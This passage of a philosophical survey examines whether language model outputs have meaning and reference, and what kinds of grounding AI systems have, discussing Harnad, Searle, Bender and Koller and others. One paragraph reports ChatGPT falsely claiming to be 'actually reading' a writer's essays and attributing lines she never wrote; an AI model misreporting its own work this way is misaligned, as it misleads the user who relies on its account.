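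Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, criticises the chain theory for a different reason. Externalists often use the example of "water", which refers to H₂O and not to an imaginary liquid, XYZ, that looks exactly the same. On Mandelkern and Linzen's version of externalism, this is because H₂O is part of the word's history. Ostertag denies that a word's history generally determines its reference. If he is right, the history of the training text is not enough to show that a language model's words refer to anything.

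In 2021, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed that a system can, without any intention to refer, denote whatever object is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of a model's information under that name comes from the boxer Muhammad Ali, then a message telling another Muhammad his credit score would refer to Ali. This is a good objection to any theory that gives each string a single referent, but a theory could avoid it by letting the referent vary with the conversation.

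*Technohybridism* (2026) lists Grindrod, Cappelen and Dever among those who think that a system's outputs can have content even if the system has no mental states. The philosopher Gareth Evans's older theory of names helps make this plausible. He distinguished between producers of a naming practice, who deal directly with the thing named, and consumers, who learn the practice from others. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". A model trained only on text would be a consumer of every name it uses, so its "Paris" could refer to the city, but that reference would depend on people who had been there. Evans thought that consumers must also intend to take part in the practice, so applying his theory to models means dropping that condition.

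Millikan's theory of functions avoids this problem. On this theory, a word's function, like a heart's, depends on its history and not on any thought that accompanies it. People keep reproducing the word "Paris" because using it for the city helps speakers and listeners. A new instance of the word inherits this function if the word's past usefulness helps explain why someone or something produced that instance. An ant that happens to trace "Paris" in the sand doesn't meet this condition, but a model arguably does, because training has made its output depend on how people have used the word.

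### Copies and new names

Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* uses the name *bibliotechnism* for the view that a language model is much like a library or a photocopier, and that its words inherit their meaning from its training text. In their version, language models transmit what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. When an author writes "Paris", the word refers to the city, and so does the same word in a photocopy, even if the page blew into a faulty photocopier by accident.

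Unlike photocopiers, language models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that draws single words at random from a body of text. Each word it prints is a copy, so each can refer. But they judge that if it happened to print "Paris is the capital of France", the sentence as a whole would be meaningless, like letters formed in sand by the wind. Another program swaps the names in existing sentences, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is new and false, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

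Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve *intelligibility*, meaning that someone could understand the text by following the conventions of the language. Preserving grammar isn't enough in general, because a grammatical sentence can be nonsense. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, but they would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. A new sentence can therefore inherit the meanings of its words from the training text, along with whatever connects those meanings.

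Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond by imagining a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts could end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility. But the imaginary community would understand its model's output, just as we understand ours. The example shows that the weights alone don't determine what the words mean, which externalists already accept.

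Lederman and Mahowald think names that a model makes up pose a more serious problem. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them without identifying them. GPT-4 wrote that "Marion Starlight" criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, played a critical role in the Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name refers to Robespierre. If nobody used it for him in the training text, the name can't have inherited its reference from that text.

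In Lederman and Mahowald's other example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses the names to describe it. The training text can't mention these parts, because they didn't exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald don't report testing this task, but they cite earlier experiments that suggest models can do it.

A defender of bibliotechnism could look for other people who give the new name its reference. Some philosophers point to the people whose feedback shaped the model, but models without such training also write apparently meaningful text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* attributes the reference to the model's designers. In one of its examples, a father and son who are both called Samuel share an email account, and a bank's computer sends a message addressed to "SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, yet the name refers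 to one of them because people set up the system to write to the bank's customers. The essay argues that ChatGPT's words can refer in a similar way, because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers.

Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. They find it odd that only the chatbot's text would have meaning. But what the vending machine's coin detector detects also changes when its owners put it to a new use, so a defender of design intentions could accept this result.

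The user who wrote the prompt is another possible source, since she asked for a name for a real person. But Lederman and Mahowald think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to produce the same prompt, with no user intending anything. They consider readers the most promising source. One of Cappelen and Dever's proposals is that the right interpretation of a text is the one that gives its reader the most knowledge. But if a species of frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before rain, English speakers could learn about the weather from the noise, even though it intuitively isn't a word.

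These objections rule out simple theories on which all reference comes from one source, but they leave open the possibility that "Marion Starlight" gets its reference from a human, because a person wrote the prompt in the actual experiment. A sceptic can also reject the intuition about the random prompt, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the view that such names don't refer at all. The name may not even pick out Robespierre, since Saint-Just also served on the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined on the same day. Unless something in GPT-4's internal activity singled out Robespierre, the name may have no definite referent beyond the reader's best guess.

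### Whether models mean what they write

New names are easy to explain if models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models may have intentions according to *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation lets us predict accurately and easily in many circumstances. For example, if you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will probably write that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. The easiest way to predict this is to suppose that the model believes you. Saying that an apple wants to fall, by contrast, gives us no useful predictions. Such beliefs need not be conscious, and Lederman and Mahowald claim only that new names are some evidence that models have them.

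Block's lookup table is a problem for interpretationism. During its hour of conversation, the easiest way to predict the table's replies would be to attribute Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it, although it only looks up stored replies. An interpretationist can require that the attributed beliefs predict behavior in a wider range of circumstances, but anyone who agrees with Block will also want to know how a system produces its answers.

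In 2025, Cappelen and Dever defended the strongest claim, the "Whole Hog Thesis", on which systems such as ChatGPT are full linguistic agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from ordinary descriptions of these systems, such as that they answer questions. Answering a question plausibly involves knowing something, and knowing something involves believing it. On this view, a model that writes "Paris is the capital of France" is telling the user what it believes. The argument is weakest at its starting point, because we also say that a medical test "found" something without crediting the test with knowledge. Stone and Stojnić mention this usage when they argue that talk of what a chatbot "found" need not attribute a mind to it.

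### Søgaard's map of the positions

Søgaard classifies the main views by three choices: whether models have only inferential meaning or referential meaning as well, whether reference comes from a model's internal structure or from its external connections, and whether all language models qualify or only chatbots that have learned from human feedback. The combinations allow sixteen positions. Søgaard finds that people have defended five of them, and he adds a sixth of his own.

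| Position | What it implies about "Paris is the capital of France" |
|---|---|
| No semantics | The model has only a pattern of word forms. |
| Inferential meaning only | The sentence implies "Paris is in France", but "Paris" doesn't refer to the city. |
| Reference through structure | "Paris" refers because the model's representations are organised like the things they stand for. |
| Reference through chains of use | "Paris" refers because of how people used it in the training text. |
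| Reference for chatbots only | "Paris" refers only if the model has learned from human feedback. |
| Søgaard's position | Structure and chains of use can both supply reference, and chains are especially suited to names like "Paris". |

Søgaard suspects that people who deny models any semantics would, if pressed, accept that models have inferential meaning, since models can clearly infer that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not accept this. They grant for the sake of argument that a model uses "and" according to the rules of logic, but point out that an electrical switch can follow the same pattern. They conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only if the sentences it joins already mean something. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position. Søgaard counts Baggio and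 Murphy among those who defend inferential meaning without reference.

Søgaard argues against the chatbots-only view by imagining a model that is already so good at dialogue that training it on feedback changes none of its weights. The view implies that the chatbot's words refer after this training and the original model's do not, although the two are identical. Søgaard finds this absurd, but every theory that makes reference depend on history, including the chain theory he partly accepts, allows identical systems to differ in this way.

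He also thinks that requiring only a chain of use is too permissive. A model that had learned only that capital letters tend to follow full stops would have the same causal connection to its training text as a much better model, yet nobody would say it understood the text. This is a good objection if the chain theory is meant to explain understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen's claim is about what words refer to. A very poor model could print a word that refers to Paris, just as a photocopier can.

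### Meaning without understanding, and usefulness without meaning

Lucy's remark is about Peano even though she knows almost nothing about him. If a model's words refer in the same way, that fact tells us little about what the model understands. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton similarly distinguishes responding to the norms of a language from being responsible for what one says. A model can change its answer when a user corrects it about the capital of France, but Leighton denies that it makes a commitment anyone could hold it accountable for.

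Stone and Stojnić think critics of chatbots have a reason to accept that chatbot output is meaningful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It wrote that it was "actually reading them—every word", although it had not retrieved them, and it attributed to her lines she had not written. The claim was false only if "reading" had its ordinary meaning. If the output had no meaning, critics could complain that it misled her, but not that it was untrue.

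Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the output is false as readers naturally interpret it. They call this interpretation *ersatz* meaning, which readers attribute by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text. They use it to explain why meaningless output can still be useful. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a model writes that a bat can, she will take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant. She can learn something true this way even if the word itself means nothing.

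Pretence explains how people interpret the text but not why the text is so often right. An ant that traced the name of a country's capital would be right by luck, but a good language model can name the capitals of most countries, so something in the model must carry information that distinguishes Paris from Lyon, even if its sentences are meaningless. Conversely, the sentences could have their ordinary meaning because of how people use English, even if nothing inside the model was about France.

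## What grounding is and what kinds there are

If the word "Paris" in a chatbot's answer refers to the city, it may do so only because people use the word that way. That would not satisfy Premise 4, under which a system understands reality only if it has grounding of its own, a connection between its symbols or internal states and the things they are about. Researchers use "grounding" for several different connections, and a system can have some without the others.

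### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad introduced the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. He asked how a system's symbols could have an interpretation of their own, instead of one that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase that *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes. His main illustration was someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every character she looks up is defined by more characters she doesn't know. An adult might eventually decipher the language, because she already speaks another one and knows what people tend to talk about. But someone learning her first language this way would have nothing to start from. Harnad thought that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the second learner's position.

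Harnad's remedy was to connect some symbols to something other than symbols. An *iconic* representation is an analogue of the pattern an object projects onto the senses, and it lets us tell whether two things look the same. A *categorical* representation keeps only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from others, such as horses from cows, so it lets us identify a horse we have never seen before. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, these two kinds ground a basic set of symbols, and combining those symbols produces the rest. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description, and then recognise one at first sight. He expected neural networks to learn the categories while a symbolic program combined their names.

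Neural networks can now learn categories from photographs, but a language model trained only on text can connect words only to other words. In *Language Writ Large*, written as a conversation with ChatGPT, Harnad (2024) denies that such models understand. He distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through verbal description. Indirect grounding works for people because they have already grounded some of the words in the description directly, which a language model has not done. Harnad is surprised by how well the model performs without direct grounding. He tentatively suggests that regularities in language help it, for example that sentences may partly resemble what they describe.

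### Adding cameras and limbs

An obvious response is to give the computer senses and a body. Searle considered this suggestion, the *robot reply*, in his 1980 paper on the Chinese room. If the computer were inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, it could find a hamburger and pick it up, so its symbol for hamburgers would be connected to real ones.

Searle responds by putting the man from the Chinese room inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms. The man doesn't know this and follows his rules as before. In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2025) describes Searle's view as being that cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese". Searle adds that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes part of his case, because the reply makes understanding depend on causal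 relations with the world and not just on a program. He is right, but a defender of AI can accept this, because Premise 2 is only that running a program is not enough, and the robot has more than a program.

In his answer, Searle assumes that the connection to hamburgers counts only if the man knows about it. But the camera's symbols carry information about hamburgers even if he doesn't know it. His ignorance shows that he doesn't understand Chinese, but it leaves open whether the whole system does. Müller says that Searle has set the task of explaining how a system can understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator doesn't. Explaining how brains understand is a similar task, since the neurons that process vision receive only signals from other cells.

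Searle also assumes that he can play the robot's part as easily as the computer's. Harnad accepts the Chinese room argument against chatbots but thinks it fails against robots. A program is the same program whatever runs it, so Searle can run the chatbot's program himself and report that he understands nothing. But seeing and moving are physical processes, not just steps in a program. If Searle leaves them to the camera and the motors, he is only part of the robot. If he looks with his own eyes, he will see a hamburger whenever a certain symbol comes up, and he might start to learn what the symbol means.

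Harnad therefore distinguishes two versions of Turing's test. To pass T2, a machine must converse so well that nobody can tell it from a person. To pass T3, it must also match what people can do with their senses and bodies, and its words must connect with those abilities. He thinks that understanding a sentence also *feels* like something, though he admits that nobody can explain why a machine with all our abilities would need that feeling. So he does not claim that passing T3 would guarantee understanding. This fits premise 4, which treats grounding as necessary but not sufficient for understanding.

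### The vector grounding problem

Older AI programs manipulated separate symbols, whereas language models calculate with vectors, which are lists of numbers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether Harnad's problem also arises for these models. A network adds and multiplies its vectors according to their numerical values alone. The *vector grounding problem* is how those vectors could be about things in the world, and not just related to one another, without depending on an outside interpreter. The vectors for "horse" and "pony" can be close together, reflecting a similarity between the animals that the spellings don't. But closeness is a relation between vectors, and doesn't by itself connect either of them to an animal.

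Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people mean by grounding.

*Referential grounding* connects a representation to the thing it represents. The name "Paris" and a map of Paris both have it because both are about the city.

*Sensorimotor grounding* connects a word to a system's own representations of perception and movement. For example, someone's concept of football may be linked to the movement of kicking, the sight of a pitch and the sound of a foot hitting the ball.

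*Relational grounding* connects words to other words, as when a child learns that bachelors are unmarried men. The Chinese dictionary provides only this kind. Language models acquire it from statistics about which words occur together.

*Communicative grounding* is what people do in conversation to make sure they have understood each other. If part of a sentence is garbled, the listener asks the speaker to repeat it. A chatbot does something similar when it asks a user which Paris she means.

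*Epistemic grounding* connects words to a store of information. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, compared a patient's symptoms with a database of medical facts and rules. A language model that retrieves documents before it answers also has this kind of grounding.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds connect representations to more representations. If the word "football" gets its meaning from a stored image of a football, something must make that image about footballs. Perhaps the image resembles them, but then it is the resemblance that connects it to the world, rather than the link between word and image. Similarly, speakers can settle on a shared meaning only if their own thoughts already have meaning, and the entries in a medical database need meaning as much as the answers based on them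 do. The main exception is logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other expressions. Harnad also exempts such words, since nobody can point to an "if", but he estimates that at least 95% of the vocabulary has referents.

The 2023 version of the paper illustrates the difference between sensorimotor and referential grounding with an imaginary model trained on recordings of people's sensory signals and movements. This model would have as much sensorimotor grounding as possible and might talk more convincingly than any language model, but it would still learn only from records of other people's contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that its sensorimotor grounding wouldn't guarantee that its states referred to anything. They accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but consider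 this a difference of degree.

The elimination argument is not entirely fair to Harnad, who wants the senses to connect words with horses, not only with stored images of horses. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* points out that Coelho Mollo and Millière recognise this second sense of "sensorimotor grounding", which means direct contact between a system's sensors and the world. Their objection that representations only lead to more representations does not apply to direct contact, so to answer Harnad they have to show that a system can do without it.

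### Whether reports from other people are enough

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state has referential grounding if it carries information about something in the world, and if evolution, learning or training selected it *because* it carries that information. The second condition comes from the selection view of meaning, which holds that a frog's signal can be wrong about a lead pellet.

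Coelho Mollo and Millière think text can satisfy the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. A language model's states can carry information about uranium in the same way, because its training text was written by people describing a world that included uranium. For the second condition, in a later blog post about the paper, they rely mainly on the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. If this training rewards true answers, it preserves internal states that help produce them, and those states help because they carry information about the world. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone may be enough in domains with strict rules, such as board games.

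The argument from further training is weaker when people decide which answers are true. If they share a mistaken belief, such as the one about Napoleon's height, training will favour states that track the belief over states that track the facts. This matters less for subjects people nearly always get right, because a state that tracks the facts will score just as well.

Harnad could also reply that someone who has only read about uranium has still seen metal and felt heavy things. Her indirect grounding rests on her own direct grounding, while the model's rests entirely on other people's. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this total dependence is a substantial difference from biological systems, but not that it rules out reference. So the main disagreement is whether a system needs some direct contact with the world, or only needs to learn from people who had it. Harnad's dictionary example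 shows that the learner wouldn't *know* what the characters stood for, but that doesn't settle the disagreement, because people can refer to things they know almost nothing about.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant to the vector grounding problem, but considers the problem still unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution would be undermined if a state could meet both conditions without being about anything.

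A simple automatic controller may be one example. In a reader's comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also choose such a controller's internal states because they guide successful behaviour. If the two conditions are so easy to meet, meeting them is little evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree, since they say that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language. Their account therefore challenges premise 5, but it doesn't show that language models understand anything.

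### Solving the problem or avoiding it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem, rather than solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. Suppose someone wants to know what colour snow is. She can interpret what a book says or what a language model outputs, or she can go and look at some snow. The model has no counterpart to looking, so its answer depends on what people have written.

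Floridi and colleagues use $h$ for the person's situation, which includes what she knows and what she wants to find out. $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is the set of propositions that an idealised person could get from reliable text in that situation, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ is the set that people would take the model's output to express. The model's answer is sound if

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h),$$

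which means that the output makes no claim that the reliable text doesn't support. A hallucination is a proposition in the first set but not in the second. By this definition a hallucination can be true by luck, and a false answer isn't a hallucination if the reliable sources contain the same mistake. The definition also makes ambiguous questions risky, because people in different situations may type the same prompt. To be safe, the model should claim only what the sources support in all of those situations.

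This analysis explains clearly how models can be useful without direct access to the world, but it is less convincing as an argument that their meaning is borrowed. In the framework, output becomes a claim about the world only when a user interprets it, which leaves out the possibility that the model's internal states already have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that these states depend on people for their connection to the world, but they don't think this means the states depend on people to interpret them. The pupil who learned about rust from a textbook depends on other people only in the first way. Premise 3 requires that the model depend on people as interpreters, whereas Floridi and colleagues' argument mainly shows that it depends on them as sources.

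*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* responds to Coelho Mollo and Millière by questioning the idea that reference is a single link between a word and a thing. It proposes that people refer through a *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and ways of using and correcting a word. A Parisian's profile of Paris might include the smell of the metro, while a foreigner's might consist mostly of facts about France. A language model has no memories or perceptions of the city, but people's profiles leave traces in text, and training can turn these traces into numerical relations between the model's vectors. These relations help the model distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas and keep to the right one throughout a conversation. On this view, a model could acquire referential grounding through relational grounding. The paper calls the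 result derivative and denies that it amounts to human reference or understanding.

Profiles help explain how a model *uses* a name, which a chain of past uses doesn't explain. But a profile can't supply reference by itself. Sherlock Holmes, who never existed, has a more detailed profile than most people who have ever lived. In the paper, causal chains are still necessary, and profiles are an addition to them. Some profiles are richer than others, so if profiles are part of grounding, grounding probably comes in degrees.

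### Four systems compared

The table below applies the five kinds to four types of system. The last column covers robots trained to choose their movements based on what their sensors detect.

| Kind | Text-only model | Model trained on images and text | Agent with search and sensors | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | Disputed: its links to things run through what people wrote | Disputed: photographs add a shorter link, but its states may track only patterns of pixels | Sensors link the whole system to particular things; the model's own states remain disputed | Strongest case: training can favour states that help actions succeed |
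| Sensorimotor | No | Partly: it can link words to images but not to movements | Only if the model has learned to link words to sensor data | Yes, if it links words to what it senses and does |
| Relational | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it processes language |
| Communicative | Yes, to the extent that it can clear up misunderstandings | Same, and it can ask about a shared picture | Same, and it can check what a user says | Same, and it may be able to point at things |
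| Epistemic | Only if facts stored in its weights count | Same | Yes, through search | Only if it has a store of information to consult |

The agent is the hardest to classify. Suppose that its harness, the software around the model, reads a thermometer and adds "19 degrees" to the prompt. For the language model this is more text, much as the camera's symbols are more Chinese for Searle's man. But the number changes with the temperature of the room, so the whole system has a connection to the room that the model couldn't have got from its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the content in such a system belongs to the model, to another component or to the whole arrangement while it is running.

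Having a body doesn't guarantee grounding either. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think a language model's states gain any new reference if engineers attach the finished model to a robot and use it only to translate spoken requests into commands. They contrast this with systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language, records of movements, and signals about the position of the robot's body. However well these robots perform, some of their internal states exist because they helped the robot choose actions that changed its surroundings in the intended way.

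Whether it is true that "AI systems are ungrounded" therefore depends on the system and the kind of grounding. All four systems have relational grounding, assuming that the robot processes language. The text-only model lacks sensorimotor grounding, but a robot that connects its words with what it senses and does has it. Whether a system has referential grounding depends on whether indirect contact with the world is enough and on what the system's internal states track.

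This makes it easy to defend premises 4 and 5 with different kinds of grounding in mind. Premise 4 is most plausible for referential grounding, because a system whose states weren't about anything could hardly understand reality. Premise 5 is easiest to defend for sensorimotor grounding, because a text-only model clearly has no senses. But the conclusion follows only if both premises concern the same kind. A sceptic who means sensorimotor grounding has to explain why understanding requires it, and can't apply the argument to robots that have it. A sceptic who means referential grounding has to show that the internal states of existing systems don't refer to anything, and pointing out that a system lacks cameras and limbs isn't enough.

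## How much of the world can be learned from text

Premise 5, that existing AI systems lack grounding, is most plausible for language models trained only on text, whose only contact with the world is through what people have written about it. To test the premise, we need to know how much a learner could find out about the world from words alone.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what any of it means ("NLU" stands for "natural language understanding"). By "form" they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a file. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language:

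$$M \subseteq E \times I.$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents. The relation $M$ contains each pair $(e, i)$ in which people can use the expression $e$ to convey the intent $i$. For example, $e$ might be "Open the window!" and $i$ the speaker's wish for someone to open the window beside her. Understanding an expression means working out $i$ from $e$. Bender and Koller also recognise conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever people use an expression. They think it too must connect with something outside language, for instance by making a sentence true or false of the world.

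Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see either island. But it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

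O handles small talk well, because its replies only have to sound right. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O has never encountered rope or a coconut, so it repeats something B often said in similar exchanges, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think O can't help her, because that would require connecting words with objects, as well as reasoning and creativity.

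Two simpler cases leave out the reasoning. In one, a model that has read all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but has never been shown what any program does, has to run a program. In the other, a model that has learned from English text and, separately, from photographs without captions has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are unfair and say that this is the point, since the training data lack the information the tests require.

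### Whether the definitions settle the matter

If meaning links words to intents, and training supplies only words, it can seem true by definition that training doesn't supply meaning. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) reports that Bender has called it a "category error" to attribute an understanding of meaning to a system that has seen only form. Someone who thinks meaning is a matter of relations among words, or of what a system can do with them, will reject the definition and so has no reason to accept the conclusion.

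Even on Bender and Koller's definition, however, the conclusion needs a further step, because data about one side of a relation can carry information about the other. They describe the messages on the cable as a projection of A's and B's intents, and people can often work out an object's shape from its shadow. Whether O could do something similar depends on how much information the messages contain, which no definition of meaning can settle. Bender and Koller answer that people constantly form new intents, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that O works like Block's lookup table, but a learner could rely on general patterns instead.

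Michael points out that the argument also implies a weak prediction about behaviour, that a long enough conversation would eventually expose O. The catapult and the bear illustrate this, and a model that coped with both wouldn't refute it. Bender and Koller were more specific about simple arithmetic, which they suspected was beyond any pure language model. GPT-2, a model from 2019, failed their arithmetic questions. Michael reports that its successor, GPT-3, answered such questions correctly when the blogger Gwern Branwen tried it, and also gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear after careful prompting.

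A wrong answer doesn't always show that a model lacks the relevant fact. Models learn to predict text, and people tend to write about what is unusual and leave out what is obvious. The phrase "black sheep" is common although most sheep are not black. Michael gives the example of BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. It ranked "bird" first for "A robin is a ___" and second for "A robin is not a ___". BERT may not have learned how "not" changes a sentence, but its training also never rewarded it for preferring true sentences to false ones. A learner that took text at face value would overestimate how many sheep are black, while a better one might work out what people leave unsaid and correct for it.

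Bender and Koller's octopus argument covers only systems trained solely to predict text. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs, or from records of conversations that show whether the speakers succeeded. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that many of the most powerful models now also process images, audio or video, and that developers train them further on human ratings. The argument therefore doesn't apply to these systems as a whole, though it still bears on how much they could have learned from their training text.

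### What assertions reveal

One objection to the Java example is that code on GitHub includes tests, in which programmers state what result a piece of code should give. A learner that often saw `x = 3` followed by the assertion that `x` equals 3 could begin to work out what the code does. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use the tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether assertions would be enough for an ideal learner with unlimited text to work out what code does.

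This learner can consult an oracle, which tells it whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. The oracle is more informative and reliable than real text, which contains mistakes and leaves most such questions unanswered. The learner has to assign each expression an internal representation. It succeeds if a second procedure, which can't consult the oracle, can always tell from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

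The learner can always succeed if the language is *strongly transparent*, meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it occurs. Sums of whole numbers are an example, because "2+6" has the value 8 whether it stands alone or comes before "+4". The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks the oracle about each until it finds one with the same value as its target. The first match for both "2+6" and "5+3" is "8", so the two sums get the same representation. The learner can recognise any two equal sums this way.

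The method can fail if the value of an expression depends on its context. Suppose that a family of programs contains a hidden constant $M$, which may be any whole number or infinity. In each program, the function `leq()` checks whether some number $n$ is less than $M$. The learner wants to know whether `leq()` always has the same value as `True`. It asks about values of $n$ up to 1,000, and each time the oracle answers that the two are equal. If $M$ is infinite, they always will be, but if $M$ is 1,001, they will differ when $n$ is 1,001. However many values the learner asks about, some finite $M$ fits all the answers so far but makes `leq()` false for a larger $n$. The learner has to stop after finitely many questions, so it can't get every case right.

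English has many expressions whose value depends on context, such as "it" and "that". Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder than code, if anything, but don't claim to have proved anything about it.

The theorem's standard is very demanding, since a single mistake about an enormous number counts as failure. If $n$ never exceeds a million, the learner can find out all it needs to know about $M$ with about 20 questions, by halving the range each time. It is also unclear how much grounding would help. Someone who ran the programs and watched them would see only finitely many results, so she couldn't distinguish an infinite $M$ from a very large one either. The theorem is partly about the limits of learning from examples, whether or not they are text.

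The positive result has a different limit. A learner that has mastered sums can match "2+6" with "8", but it represents both by the position of a string in a list, and nothing connects that position with eight apples. Merrill and colleagues accept that an ungrounded system can't directly understand meaning if meaning is a matter of identifying things in the world. Their theorem shows that text can reveal how meanings relate to one another.

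*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) found a similar pattern in trained networks. Models of the same type as GPT-2 learned only from true statements that two expressions in a simple logical language were equal. When the language was strongly transparent, the models could consistently evaluate expressions and compare their values. They did much worse when the researchers removed only the transparency.

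### Colours and directions

If a model has learned how a set of words are related, a few examples may be enough to connect the whole set to the world. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of various sizes. For directions, the prompt contained small grids of zeros in which a 1 marked a position, each labelled with a direction such as "left". The model was then tested on describing new grids, some of which required words that were missing from the prompt's examples, such as "right". For colours, the prompt paired names with amounts of red, green and blue light, such as "red" with (255, 0, 0).

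The smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, learned the words in the examples and also applied several words it had no examples of. It might only have memorised colour codes from web pages, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the space of colours. Rotation makes every familiar code wrong but keeps similar colours close together. The model did better with rotated colours than with codes assigned at random, which suggests that it used the relations among colours as well as memory.

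GPT-3 had apparently learned from text roughly how colours relate to one another, and the examples in the prompt showed it how those relations matched the colour codes. This result, now several years old, doesn't show that the model's word "red" was connected to red things before it saw the examples, and the colour codes in the prompt were also text. But a digital camera also records colours as three numbers, so a system with a camera could use what the model learned to name the colours of real objects.

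### What text leaves out

Colours may be unusually easy to learn from text, because people often write about them and a few numbers can describe them. Xu and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covering about 4,400 words. They asked language models for the same ratings that people had given in two existing datasets. In one, 829 people had rated words for qualities such as pleasantness and concreteness. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how strongly they experienced what a word stands for through each sense and through actions with different parts of the body.

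The models' judgments matched people's most closely on qualities that had little to do with the senses or movement, less closely on sensory qualities, and least closely on actions. A model might therefore judge accurately how pleasant dancing is but misjudge how much it involves the legs or torso. People seldom write down which parts of the body they use, because readers already know from experience.

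Some of the models had learned from images as well as text, and their ratings were closer to people's on features related to vision. These models also differed in other ways, such as size, but a general improvement would not favour vision in particular, so the images probably helped. That fits Harnad's view that words alone leave something out. It also suggests that the gap is a matter of degree and that developers can narrow it one sense at a time.

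### What people born blind know about colour

The philosopher John Locke thought that words couldn't teach anyone what a colour is. He told of a blind man who said he finally understood what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Researchers can test Locke's view by studying people blind from birth, who can learn about colour only from other people and by inference.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 blind people to sort animals by their appearance. They largely agreed with sighted people about size, shape and skin texture, but not about colour. This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, because colour was the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words. The blind participants' answers suggested that they often reasoned from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. You can infer that a bird probably has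 feathers, but not whether it is brown or white.

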